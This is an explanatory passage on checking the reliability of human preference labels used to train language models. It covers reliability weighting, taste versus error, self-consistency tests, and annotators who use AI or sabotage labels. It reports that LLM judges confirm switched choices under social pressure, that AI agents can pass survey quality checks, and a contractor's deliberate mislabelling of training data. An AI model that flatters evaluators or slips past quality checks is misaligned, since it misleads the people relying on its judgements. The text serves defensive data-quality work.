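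A few gold items can break the tie here too, although, as with Dawid-Skene, they do not correct shared bias. A project can enter them as labels from an annotator whose reliability it fixes at 1. Even with gold items, training that starts in the wrong direction may fail to find the better solution. Crowd-BT's imaginary annotator cannot break the tie because its wins and losses cancel out.

### When reversing labels helps

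If an annotator has misread the scale and always marks the worse answer, reversing their labels recovers useful data. Hosseini and colleagues tested this with simulated annotators who compared stretches of robot movement. In a task where a robot arm sweeps an object into a hole, one of four annotators gave mostly reversed labels. Their method, TriTrust-PBRL, succeeded in about 85% of attempts, while the best competing method succeeded roughly half as often. A program trained on the true reward reached 100%.

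In a walking task with 500 comparisons and five annotators, two reliable annotators and three guessers produced a final reward of 263. Replacing one guesser with a reversed annotator, who consistently gives the wrong label, raised the reward to 533. This advantage had disappeared by 3,000 comparisons. A consistently wrong annotator can therefore be more useful than a guesser, which is also implied by log-odds weighting of votes, since it gives such an annotator a negative weight.

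The researchers also replaced their formula with Crowd-BT's on the same walking task, with two reliable annotators, two guessers and one reversed annotator. The final reward with Crowd-BT's version levelled off around 850, compared with about 950 for TriTrust-PBRL, and later became unstable. But the simulated annotators followed TriTrust-PBRL's trust formula, making more mistakes on closer pairs, so the test favoured that method. Annotators who click at random on one comparison in five would fit Crowd-BT better.

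Real annotators are rarely wrong on everything. When the simulated annotator reversed its labels only 25% or 50% of the time, the learned trust was near zero or slightly positive, so the method mostly ignored that annotator. Before reversing anyone's labels, a project should check their answers on gold items and ask how they understood the instructions. Reversed labels may also come from a software error that swapped the two answers.

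### A weight for each comparison

Many public datasets do not say who gave which label. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, published in October, therefore give each comparison its own weight. They use the Crowd-BT formula but replace the annotator's reliability q_j with a weight w_i:

$$P(\text{label}_i) = w_i\,\sigma(d_i) + (1-w_i)\,\sigma(-d_i)$$

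A weight of 1 gives ordinary DPO, 0.5 makes the label uninformative, and 0 reverses it. Without a restriction, the method could discount or reverse every label that conflicts with the model's predictions, so it adds a penalty for weights below 1. The penalty stops growing once a weight is low enough, which allows the method to reverse a label completely if the conflict is strong.

One label gives little evidence about whether it is wrong. Luo and colleagues calculate the best possible error rate for deciding whether a label is intact or reversed, assuming that both are equally likely and the true score gap is known:

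$$e = \frac{1}{1 + e^{|d|}}$$

The decision is wrong 27% of the time when the gap is one point and 1.8% of the time when it is four points. Finding every reversed label in a large dataset requires gaps of at least about the natural logarithm of the number of comparisons, which is 9.2 points for 10,000 comparisons. Few preference datasets consist only of pairs with gaps that large.

A weight for each annotator has an advantage over a weight for each comparison because it combines many labels. If an annotator is either fully reliable or fully reversed, 20 of their labels on pairs with a one-point gap are enough to tell which, with an error rate of about 1.5%. But an annotator weight cannot identify the labels that a normally careful person made while tired, and a comparison weight might.

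Luo and colleagues tested their method on Qwen2.5-1.5B with 19,852 comparisons from UltraFeedback, whose labels came from GPT-4. They flipped a share of the labels at random and used a reward model to judge the results. The table gives win rates against a model trained with DPO on the unflipped labels, averaged over three runs. PLC-DPO is another recent method that corrects individual labels.

| Labels flipped | DPO | PLC-DPO | Reliability-Weighted DPO |
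|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0 | 53.8 | 52.8 |
| 10% | 45.9 | 53.7 | 53.4 |
| 20% | 41.7 | 54.2 | 53.7 |
| 30% | 34.5 | 54.0 | 55.1 |

Both methods performed well when labels were randomly flipped, but this may not be because they found the flipped labels. Reliability-Weighted DPO flagged only about 30% of the flipped labels and 11 to 13% of the unflipped ones, and at most half of its flags were correct. PLC-DPO spread its corrections evenly over flipped and unflipped labels, yet it did equally well. Both also beat ordinary DPO when no labels were flipped. They may be correcting GPT-4's errors, or they may just be keeping the model from overfitting the labels.

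In simulations with simple numerical features and labels flipped only on clear-cut pairs, Reliability-Weighted DPO found 95% of the flipped labels and wrongly flagged 0.8% of the others. The same calculation worked less well with the language model because its preference predictions were much less confident.

### What real annotators have tested

The experiments differ most in where their labels came from:

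| Method | What gets a weight | Labels | Source of the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| RGPO on MultiPref | Each comparison, from annotators' reliabilities | Preferences between model answers | Real, identified annotators |
| RGPO on HelpSteer2 | Each comparison, from the reliability of each position in the list | Ratings of model answers | Real annotators, identities unknown |
| REALM, main test | Each annotator | Text categories | Real annotators, chosen for extreme differences |
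| REALM, further tests | Each annotator | Multiple-choice answers | Simulated annotators |
| TriTrust-PBRL | Each annotator, with negative values allowed | Comparisons of robot movement | Simulated annotators |
| Reliability-Weighted DPO | Each comparison | GPT-4's preferences | Random flips by the researchers |

Only the RGPO experiment on MultiPref applies weights to preferences between language model answers from annotators who can be identified. In that experiment, RGPO raised the length-corrected AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard win rates by at most three points with DPO and seven with SimPO. RGPO gained 20 points on HelpSteer2, but in a setting where SimPO had damaged the model and the annotators' identities were unknown. REALM's largest gains came with simulated annotators or pools that had unusually many bad annotators. Simulated annotators make mistakes independently, so tests that use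 them leave out shared biases, which cause errors in joint methods as easily as in Dawid-Skene.

A project with overlapping labels can start with Dawid-Skene and ordinary training, since that combination produced most of RGPO's gain and lets staff inspect the labels before training. If each comparison has only one label but the annotators are known, joint learning with some gold items and shared comparisons is more suitable. Weights for individual comparisons are mainly useful when annotator identities are missing.

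In each case, the team should repeat the training with several random seeds and include an unweighted control run on the same number of comparisons. It should also test the reward model on comparisons that trusted people labelled independently, because on a held-out set of the original labels, the model would score higher for reproducing the annotators' mistakes.

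## When annotators disagree because they want different things

Dawid-Skene and related methods assume that every comparison has one better answer. Suppose ten annotators label the same comparisons. Seven prefer brief answers and three prefer thorough ones. In a third of the comparisons, the two answers differ only in length. In the rest, one answer is clearly better for everyone. All ten are equally careful, and 95% of the time they pick the answer they want.

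The seven match the majority on 95% of comparisons. The three match it just as often in the clear cases but only 5% of the time when the answers differ only in length, so they score 65% overall. Someone who likes brief answers but guesses on two thirds of the comparisons would also score 65%, so a 75% cutoff removes both this person and the three careful annotators. Log-odds weights keep them all but give each about a fifth of the weight of the others, even on the clear cases, where the three are as accurate as anyone. If the program estimates reliability separately for length-only comparisons, perhaps to find gaps in knowledge, the three score 5% there and receive a negative weight, so their votes count in favor of brief answers. Huang and colleagues likewise assume a single true preference for every MultiPref comparison, so a low reliability score there may partly reflect unusual taste.

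The reward model then learns an exaggerated version of the majority's taste. With everyone's labels, 68% of the choices on length-only pairs favour the brief answer, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives it a lead of 0.75 points. If the project removes or reverses the three annotators' labels, the share rises to 95% and the lead to 2.9 points. The pool may also misrepresent the users. If users were evenly divided, a random pool of ten annotators would have a 17% chance of containing three or fewer who prefer thorough answers.

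### How much disagreement is taste

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined the individual labels behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2, including comparisons that NVIDIA had left out of HelpSteer2 because annotators disagreed too much. They called a comparison diverging if annotators preferred different answers and at least one annotator had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of comparisons in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. In 11% of all MultiPref comparisons and 15% of all HelpSteer2 comparisons, annotators on both sides considered their choice significantly better.

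These rates alone do not show that tastes differ. Four annotators who want the same thing and each err independently 10% of the time would split on 34% of comparisons, and three such annotators would split on 27%. Zhang and colleagues therefore read samples of the diverging pairs and recorded why people might have disagreed, allowing several causes per pair. These were the most common:

| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
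|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than mistakes, but the table only weakly supports this. The researchers inferred the causes from the texts, without asking the annotators. Most pairs of answers differ somewhat in length, so they could easily have attributed a careless label to length. Applying the same categories to pairs on which annotators agreed would show how much length explains. The errors row also matters for quality control, because a project is right to look for a correct answer in those cases.

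Disagreement is more likely to reflect taste when the same people consistently take the same side. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people each rated the same 150 chatbot requests for harmfulness from 0 to 100. Annotators with more experience of online toxicity tended to give higher ratings, while more educated, male or liberal annotators tended to give lower ones. Such traits explained 2.3% of the variance in ratings, or 6.9% when combinations of traits were included, compared with 27% for features of the requests. Tailoring safety models to individual annotators improved predictions of their ratings.

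The ratings therefore contain stable personal differences, but demographic and psychological traits explain only a small part of them. The amount of disagreement in *PluriHarms* is a poor guide to ordinary data because the researchers chose requests to provoke disagreement, drawing 64% of them from the middle three of eleven levels of harm.

### Labels without a settled opinion behind them

Some dissent may express no preference at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, argue that projects should find out whether labels record preferences before deciding how to combine them. A later version of the paper has the title *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. The argument draws on survey research, including a 1964 study in which the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people's answers to a policy question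 were almost unrelated to their answers to the same question months earlier. The paper distinguishes genuine preferences from three other kinds of response:

- A non-attitude, where the annotator has no opinion but answers because the task requires it.
- A constructed preference, which the annotator forms on the spot from whatever the wording or context makes prominent.
- A measurement artifact, where the annotator misunderstands the task or answers a different question. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive.

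Each kind needs a different remedy. A project can discard non-attitudes, but the label of someone who read "helpful" differently reflects a real opinion, and a clearer question would have solved the problem without discarding it. Constructed preferences are the hardest to judge. They change with the context, but users also form their opinion of a chatbot's answer on the spot, so these labels may still predict what users will like.

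In PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot answers on a 100-point scale, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases where the same annotator had scored the same model's identical answer to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. One person gave "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 as a reply to "Hello". They classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled view. One of the constructed preferences involved a noncommittal answer to whether Kanye West is a good role model. The annotator scored it 87 and 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other.

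These proportions describe only cases the researchers selected for being inconsistent, so they do not show how common non-attitudes are. The classification also depends on guessing what annotators were thinking. The researchers counted all 18 cases with greetings and similar content as non-attitudes largely because they could not imagine a preference that would explain the scores.

The paper's broader rates of inconsistency are too high or too uncertain to use as error rates. It reports that 136 of 683 similar pairs in PRISM, or 19.9%, had scores at least 15 points apart. But in 71 of the 136, the two answers were not identical, so different scores may have been right. A robustness check at the same similarity threshold gives a rate of 54.9% across 43,933 pairs, but these probably include many different answers to the same prompt.

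In *PluriHarms*, 240 of 673 pairs of ratings (36%) were counted as inconsistent. The ratings cover seven pairs of similar requests. In four of these pairs, the researchers considered one request more harmful than the other, and about 106 of the 240 supposed inconsistencies were annotators giving that request the higher rating.

Two smaller experiments give more direct evidence that some preferences are weak. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants repeated 74% of their strong preferences after three days but only 59% of their slight ones. These percentages come from 46 and 29 comparisons, so the difference could be due to chance. Wu's experiment secretly switched some of the workers' choices. One worker had picked an answer that explained why Lucifer is called the morning star, but praised the rejected answer as "specific and accurate" when it was presented as their own choice, even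 though it contained factual errors. However, 40% of the workers showed some awareness of the switches, and some justifications described the answer the worker had originally chosen. Those workers may have had a preference but not objected to the switch.

### Testing for a stable preference

Ghafouri and colleagues propose four tests of whether an annotator's preferences are stable. Duplicate items test consistency over time. A framing test presents the same content in different words, and an order test swaps the positions of the two answers. The fourth test checks whether the annotator takes a coherent position across different items that involve the same value.

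For choices between two answers, the score on each of the first three tests is the share of repeated items on which the annotator gives the same response:

$$T_a = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\big[\,r_a(x,c_1) = r_a(x,c_2)\,\big]$$

Here X is the set of repeated items, r_a is annotator a's choice, and c₁ and c₂ are the two conditions, such as two dates or two wordings. The project combines the test scores into one reliability, for example by taking their average or minimum, and uses it as the annotator weight in the scaled loss. Because this weight is based on how often annotators agree with themselves, it does not penalize the three who like thorough answers. But it gives too much weight to people who guess. Someone who flips a coin matches their own earlier choice half the time, so they get half the weight of a perfectly consistent annotator. Using 2T_a − 1 instead would reduce this weight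 to zero.

How the project combines the scores also matters. Someone who always clicks left fails only the order test, so taking the lowest of the three scores removes them, while averaging the scores leaves them with two thirds of their weight. Someone who always picks the longer answer keeps full weight either way. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap, since an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean informative will also be consistent. They recommend looking for such differences in interpretation with interviews and statistical tests of whether particular items work differently for different groups.

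A framing test needs two versions of a request that ask the same thing. The researchers considered three of the *PluriHarms* pairs equivalent, and 16.7% of the ratings on these pairs differed by more than 30 points. Two requests to sabotage a nuclear reactor received average harm ratings of 80 and 65, although they differed mainly in technical wording. In another pair, about how to reverse-engineer an app, only the first version ruled out exploiting the app's weaknesses and only the second asked for "detailed steps", so a careful annotator could reasonably rate them differently. One researcher made these judgements, and a project using them as a test would need several people to check each pair.

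For routine work, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items between the original and the repeat. Adding 500 repeats to 10,000 labels at 50 cents each would raise the cost from $5,000 to $5,250. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator, which is enough to notice someone who guesses on everything but too few to weight an annotator's labels precisely. If an annotator matches their earlier choice on 16 of 20 repeats, the 95% interval for their rate of self-agreement runs from 58% to 92%.

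### Where the 18.6% figure comes from

The same paper reports that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority harm judgement for 18.6% of prompts. Its conclusion says this filtering removes "only the most inconsistent annotators", but the calculation in the appendix supports a lower figure and removes far more annotators than that phrase suggests.

The researchers used the *PluriHarms* ratings. Language models first sorted the requests into harm themes such as privacy or self-harm. For each annotator and theme with at least five requests, the researchers then calculated

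$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the annotator's ratings within the theme}}{\text{expected variance in a random set of that annotator's ratings}}$$

They split the annotators at the median of this ratio into a more consistent half and a less consistent half. For every prompt, they repeatedly drew five annotators from the whole pool or from one of the halves, and counted the prompt as harmful if most of the five rated it above 50. Using the more consistent half changed the majority label on 17 prompts, and using the less consistent half changed it on 11.

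The published figure appears to combine two results, since 17 of 150 prompts is 11.3% and adding the other 11 gives 18.7%. Only the first result is an effect of filtering out inconsistent annotators. That filter removes half the pool, and removing a random half would also change some labels, but the appendix gives no figure for this comparison.

No annotator rated the same request twice, so a high ratio does not mean that annotators contradicted themselves. Suppose one annotator rates five privacy requests 20, 35, 50, 65 and 80, in order of severity, and another rates all five 60. The second annotator's ratio is zero, which the researchers treat as a sign of stable preferences. If the first annotator's ratings vary as much within the privacy theme as they do overall, the ratio is 1, which they take to suggest weak preferences or none. *PluriHarms* deliberately includes requests that range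 from harmless to severe, so the first annotator may be the better judge.

The choice of filter also changes how harmful requests are judged to be. The more consistent half of annotators rated requests about 13 points more harmful on average, which Ghafouri and colleagues see as evidence that inconsistent annotators bias the labels towards permissiveness. But it could equally mean that the filter removes people with a permissive view. They found that demographic and psychological traits hardly predicted who was inconsistent, so the filter probably would not exclude one obvious social group. They say it is still unknown whether the filter would improve a reward model.

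### One standard or several

A chatbot has to either answer a borderline request or refuse it, even when annotators disagree about which is better, so the developer has good reason to write one standard and ask annotators to apply it. Exam markers similarly apply a marking scheme without needing to agree with every line of it. If the guidelines tell annotators to prefer brief answers, an annotator who likes thorough ones can still label the brief answer as better. Outsiders can also criticize a written standard, and the developer can revise it.

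*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) takes this approach. It found that human annotators often reacted to alarming words without applying the written definitions. For example, they flagged political criticism of public figures and death threats with no identifiable target. The paper recommends language models partly because they can reread the latest definitions for every conversation. On harassment, three people were not unanimous in 43 of every 1,000 conversations, compared with 38 for three language models. But the test had only 392 conversations, so the gap amounts to about two of them. Models may also agree because they misread a definition in the same way.

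Critics argue that removing dissent settles a question of values without anyone admitting it. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) warns that treating all disagreement as annotation error can discard the variety of human values, though it concedes that error and differences in values are hard to tell apart in practice. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) object that majority voting treats three problems alike. Annotators who misunderstand the task need training, an ambiguous policy needs clearer wording, and a conflict of values needs a discussion about whose views to include.

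Clarifying a labeling guideline often means choosing between values. A ban on "offensive language", for example, does not settle whether a history lesson may quote it, so whoever writes the gold answers used to check annotators makes that choice for everyone. In *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024), Gen-Z and Millennial raters identified bias in some images where Gen-X and expert raters did not. If the experts had supplied the gold answers, the younger raters would have looked less reliable.

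Even methods designed to keep disagreement can keep only some kinds of it. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) keeps disagreement about how much better one answer is, but only when everyone prefers the same answer. It would therefore exclude the disagreement involving the three annotators who like thorough answers.

The argument for a single standard is convincing when someone has written that standard down, but it does not justify using the majority's taste instead. A developer whose guidelines say to prefer shorter answers has made a decision and can defend it. Without such a guideline, if a program removes three annotators for preferring longer answers, the decision depends on who happened to be in the pool.

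### Keeping taste apart from carelessness

A project can limit gold items to comparisons that the guidelines settle, such as a correct answer against a wrong one. If the guidelines don't cover length, a pair that differs only in length should not be a gold item. The developer can add a rule about length, but should explain it to annotators before testing them on it.

Comparing several measures then helps distinguish careful annotators who disagree from careless ones. The table uses the earlier example and assumes that annotators' errors on repeated comparisons are independent. The gold items are all clear cases, and the longer answer is better in half of them.

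| Annotator | Right on gold items | Matches own earlier choice | Matches the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, likes brief answers | 95% | 90.5% | 95% |
| Careful, likes thorough answers | 95% | 90.5% | 65% |
| Likes brief answers, guesses on two thirds | 65% | 54.5% | 65% |
| Always picks the longer answer | 50% | 100% | 33% |

The other two measures can distinguish the second annotator from the third, but agreement with the majority cannot. Gold items also identify the annotator who always picks the longer answer.

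When there are too few gold items, a project can estimate reliability within groups of annotators who want similar things. In the example, the three who like thorough answers agree with one another on 90.5% of comparisons but with each of the other seven on only 63.5%. The project can identify the two groups from these rates, and running Dawid-Skene separately within each gives the three a high reliability. It should use half of the comparisons to find the groups and the other half to score their members, because people grouped for agreeing with one another will look reliable on the labels used to group them. Everyone should still answer the same gold items, since people who share a lazy shortcut also form a consistent group.

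Grouping annotators by nationality or gender is simpler than grouping them by their choices, but less precise. *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (2023) found differences in agreement between American and Indian raters and between men and women when they judged the safety of conversations. But personal traits had only a small effect in *PluriHarms*, which suggests that choices are a better basis for grouping.

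To examine those choices, Oesterling and colleagues train a simple model for each annotator that predicts an "unsafe" label from the presence of concepts such as ammunition in a text. Comparing the models shows which concepts lead different annotators to call something unsafe. The predictions were over 80% accurate, but the annotators in that test were language models. The researchers also used the method on human safety labels to find differences between demographic groups.

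The dataset should keep every annotator's label, with an anonymous identifier, even if training later uses a single combined answer. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses the share of annotators who prefer an answer as a soft label. If seven of ten prefer the brief answer, its label is 0.7, and using that in place of γ in the corrected loss gives a fitted lead of 0.85 points. Training on all ten labels separately would favour the same lead. With two annotators, though, the share can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, which is a poor estimate of opinion among users.

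A single score gap also can't distinguish a pair of answers that nobody feels strongly about from a pair that people strongly disagree on. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on combined HelpSteer2 ratings. It predicted an average gap of 1.57 points between answers when annotators agreed, and 1.34 points when they strongly preferred different answers. The researchers also trained models that predict a range of scores for each answer. These models identified divided opinions better than standard reward models did, by 0.16 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

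Keeping the minority's labels does not by itself give the minority the answers it wants, because a language model trained to maximize the score will still tend towards brief answers if they lead by 0.85 points. The developer can either let users choose a length or write a default into the guidelines. Before dropping any annotators, the project should compare the filter's effect with that of removing the same number at random. Removing three of the ten at random would, on average, leave 68% of the length-only labels favouring brief answers, so a rise to 95% would show that the filter is selecting annotators by taste.

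## Annotators who pass the checks without judging the answers

When an annotator answers a gold item correctly, the people running the project assume that the annotator judges ordinary comparisons with the same care. That assumption fails if the annotator recognises the gold items, lets an AI tool choose the answers, or deliberately mislabels other comparisons.

Suppose two annotators are tested on gold items that careful people get right 95% of the time. The first annotator is careful on 80% of all comparisons and guesses on the rest. The second recognises 80% of the gold items, answers those carefully and guesses on everything else. Both average 86% on the gold items and have a 70% chance of passing a test that requires 17 correct answers out of 20. But on ordinary comparisons that are just as clear, the first annotator is right 86% of the time and the second only 50%.

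### Fresh gold

Any gold item can become recognisable if it stays in use long enough. The remedy is to keep adding items that nobody in the pool has seen and to score them separately. On those items, the second annotator above scores no better than someone guessing.

The new items may be harder, so the project should compare each annotator's drop in score with the average drop across the pool. The project can also test annotators by repeating ordinary comparisons, which requires no new answer key. Real annotators' scores may drop less than in this example, since people who recognise some of the gold items may still put some effort into the rest.

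Fresh gold does little against AI tools, which can answer a new item as well as an old one.

### Contractors who used AI

The main recent account of AI use by paid annotators is *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), which 404 Media published on 22 September. Cox obtained internal documents and interviewed three contractors who work on OpenAI projects. The reported tasks include rating and critiquing ChatGPT's answers, which is close to preference labelling, though contractors may not always choose between two answers.

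According to one of the documents, some projects involve more than 10,000 contractors. Another sets rules for contractors who review other people's work. These reviewers may not use AI, including Grammarly and AI translation. They also may not use AI detectors, because the detectors "are not reliable". They must judge the overall pattern of someone's work rather than a single clue, and they must not tell the person why they suspect AI.

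The evidence that people lost work for using AI is mostly anonymous testimony. Two of the three contractors told Cox that it had happened to others, and one said it happened "all the time". One contractor admitted using AI and shared what they presented as their termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, which two of the contractors worked for, told Cox that its contracts ban using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one, but it gave no number of removals in its statement.

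Some workers start using AI because they are afraid of making mistakes. HuffPost Greece's *«Αιμομιξία» στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* ("'Inbreeding' in Artificial Intelligence") summarises what several anonymous AI trainers told *New Scientist*. One of them, "Carol", first used a chatbot to check her work against the guidelines because she was terrified of losing her income. She later found it easier to put everything through a language model. "Bob" had used AI against the rules before he was promoted to catching others who did. He said managers' attitudes ranged from mild tolerance to an outright ban.

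### How many crowdworkers use AI

In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33 to 46% of MTurk workers used a language model when asked to summarise a text. A follow-up found that blocking copy and paste, or showing the text as an image, reduced AI use but did not end it.

In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 people in the United States about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. Their software logged keystrokes, copying and pasting. They suspected AI use if a participant copied survey text and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, pasted something for every open question, or admitted using AI. In the basic version of the survey, these criteria flagged 4 of 50 people on Prolific and 41 of 49 on MTurk. Because the groups were small, the 95% intervals are wide, at about 2 to 19% for Prolific and 70 to 93% for MTurk. The researchers also could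 not confirm who had used AI.

Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) describes a study with much lower figures. Its detector flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 survey responses from 12 companies, and about 16% of 400 responses from MTurk. But the study looked for surveys completed by software, not by people with a chatbot's help. Prolific built the detector, funded the study and employs its lead author. Political scientist Sean Westwood, who declined to collaborate on it, points out that outsiders cannot test the detector.

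| Source | Platform | What it counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues, 2023 | MTurk | Estimated AI use in a summary task | 33–46% |
| Xu and Malkin, data from 2025 | Prolific | Suspected AI help | 8% |
| Xu and Malkin, data from 2025 | MTurk | Suspected AI help | 83.7% |
| Prolific's study, 2026 | 12 companies | Suspected automated completion | Under 1% |
| Prolific's study, 2026 | MTurk | Suspected automated completion | About 16% |

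Westwood showed in 2025 that AI systems can complete a survey on their own and pass its standard quality checks. Prolific's researchers doubt that such systems produced the MTurk responses they flagged. The flagged responses were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, whereas chatbots that took the same survey outperformed people on nearly every measure. The researchers suspect scripted bots rather than AI.

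None of these studies measured preference labelling, so their rates are only a rough guide. A preference label takes one click, so a chatbot saves the annotator from reading two long answers rather than from typing. The difference between platforms is probably more useful. Anthropic recruited through MTurk for HH-RLHF, and a project that copied its approach today could face a very different pool of workers. Xu and Malkin accepted only workers with an approval rate above 98% and still suspected AI use in most of the MTurk group.

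### Why accurate AI labels still do harm

Gold items need clear answers, and a good language model will get most of them right, so annotators who use one can pass the check. The model's answers cause problems on comparisons where people disagree. Suppose 60% of careful people prefer answer A and 40% prefer B, which gives A a lead of 0.41 points under the Bradley-Terry formula. If 30% of the annotators hand their work to the same AI tool, and it picks B, only 42% of the labels will favour A and the reward model will learn to score B higher. If the same 30% clicked at random instead, 57% of the labels would still favour A.

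In this example, the ranking reverses once AI labels make up more than a sixth of the total. If the tool prefers A instead, the ranking stays correct but A's lead grows from 0.41 to 0.94 points. Either way, the reward model learns the preferences of one AI model, although the developer paid for those of many people. If the tool is an earlier version of the model being trained, its labels can reinforce habits the model already has.

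This differs from model collapse, the decline in quality of models trained on AI-generated text. Mark Lee of the University of Birmingham told *New Scientist* that total collapse probably isn't happening in practice, and that even 10% human data can prevent it. A small share of human labels doesn't protect a reward model in this way, because the model learns the majority label on each kind of comparison.

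Labels copied from AI tools also distort reliability estimates. Annotators who use the same tool agree on nearly every comparison, including those it gets wrong, so Dawid-Skene can overestimate their reliability, as it does for annotators who always pick the longer answer. Careful annotators then lose weight in the vote and earn less under peer prediction. Gold items in which the longer answer is worse won't expose the copying if the tool gets those items right.

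An AI tool asked to check a human label may also just confirm the annotator's choice instead of giving an independent opinion. Wu repeated the experiment with switched choices on fifteen language models acting as judges. The models accepted over half of the switches when their earlier reasoning was no longer in view, and nearly all under explicit social pressure.

Some developers use AI labels openly. UltraFeedback's labels, for example, came from GPT-4. These developers know which model they are copying and can test for its biases. When annotators submit AI labels without saying so, developers can't do this, and they pay human rates for labels they could have generated themselves.

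### Choosing the worst answer on purpose

Cox also spoke to a fourth contractor, who has trained models for various AI companies. The contractor described trying to sabotage training by choosing outputs at random without paying attention, or by purposely choosing the worst one. Cox does not link these labels to OpenAI. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* quotes the contractor as doubting that the sabotage makes much difference, because hundreds of other people rate the same kind of material. One anonymous person's account doesn't show how common sabotage is.

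The contractor's doubt is reasonable when the pool is large. If 200 annotators contribute equally, all are right 95% of the time, and one starts reversing every label, the dataset's accuracy falls by less than half a percentage point. In HH-RLHF, where the most prolific workers each supplied about 4% of the data, one of them doing the same could lower it by 3.6 points.

A few planted labels can also do disproportionate harm. Projects can reduce this risk by assigning comparisons at random and capping how many labels one person supplies on any subject. A second annotator should label a sample of each person's comparisons.

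Gold items can catch sabotage without showing that it is deliberate. Someone who picks the worse answer on 20% of comparisons and is careful on the rest scores 77% on average, the same as someone who guesses on 40%. Both reduce the dataset's accuracy by the same amount on average, so the project can stop sending them work without proving a motive.

### Identity checks

In Xu and Malkin's basic MTurk survey, 41% of participants had closely related internet addresses, compared with none on Prolific. Some of them may have been working together, or one person may have held several accounts. Collecting a second preference label on the same pair of answers is useless if it comes from the same person as the first.

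An identity check can limit each person to one account and stop dismissed annotators from returning under new names. But it shows only who opened the account, and that person can still use an AI tool or let someone else do the work. Related addresses are weak evidence on their own, since people in the same home or office may share a connection. Xu and Malkin observed the addresses but did not test whether verifying identities would improve the answers.

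### Written reasons, timing and blocked pasting

A preference label alone gives a reviewer almost nothing to examine, but written justifications, such as those *HelpSteer3-Preference* required, can reveal that different workers' texts came from a common source. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, 100 of whom had collected free text from crowdworkers. Of those 100, 44 had seen AI use, and 14 of the 44 had noticed strong similarity between different workers' texts. In Xu and Malkin's survey, suspected AI answers were more alike in meaning than the others, with an average similarity of 0.54 compared with 0.35 (identical texts would score 1).

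A chatbot can write the justification too, so a good one does not prove that the annotator read the answers. Only 67% of suspected AI users passed a simple multiple-choice comprehension question, compared with 91% of the others. Xu and Malkin suspect that some people had a chatbot write their text but clicked through the multiple-choice questions themselves. An annotator who did this with preference labels would sometimes submit a well-written justification for the answer they had rejected, so reviewers can still look for justifications that do not fit the label.

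Timing records are good for catching careless clicking. Two answers of 500 words each take about four minutes to read at 250 words a minute, so a long run of 15-second labels suggests that the annotator isn't reading them in full. One quick label proves little, because an annotator may spot a fatal error in the first line. Contractors told Cox that reviewers also treat very fast work as a sign of AI use, and 28 of the 44 researchers did the same. But Xu and Malkin's suspected AI users were slower, with a median of about ten minutes compared with six for everyone else. The difference was not statistically significant, but it doesn't support the idea that AI users finish early.

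Counting how often people switch browser tabs is no better. Xu and Malkin report that frequent switching identified suspected AI use with 80% accuracy. But only 46 of the 199 participants were suspected, so assuming that nobody used AI would have been 77% accurate.

Blocking copy and paste apparently replaced some AI answers with careless ones. Xu and Malkin tried it with 51 people on MTurk and estimated that at least 27.5% may still have used AI, well below the 83.7% in the basic survey, although they had to use different criteria. However, 29% of participants now gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question. In preference labelling, the block would also hinder honest annotators, who may need to copy a quotation into a search engine or run a piece of code.

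Simply asking people not to use AI may work about as well in a pool that is already good. Xu and Malkin asked 50 people on Prolific not to use AI and suspected none of them of using it, compared with four of another 50 who were not asked. A difference this large would arise by chance about 12% of the time if the request had no effect.

### Reviewing the overall pattern

OpenAI's contractors review each other's work by eye, and there is some evidence that people can spot AI-written answers this way. In Xu and Malkin's study, two raters independently judged whether each participant's answers came from AI, and their agreement was fairly high (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72). Of the people they suspected, 80% were also flagged by copy-and-paste records or by their own admissions. But the raters cleared 11 people whom the other evidence had flagged, and nobody knows which method was right in those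 cases. Xu and Malkin warn that human review may work only until people who use AI start to hide it better.

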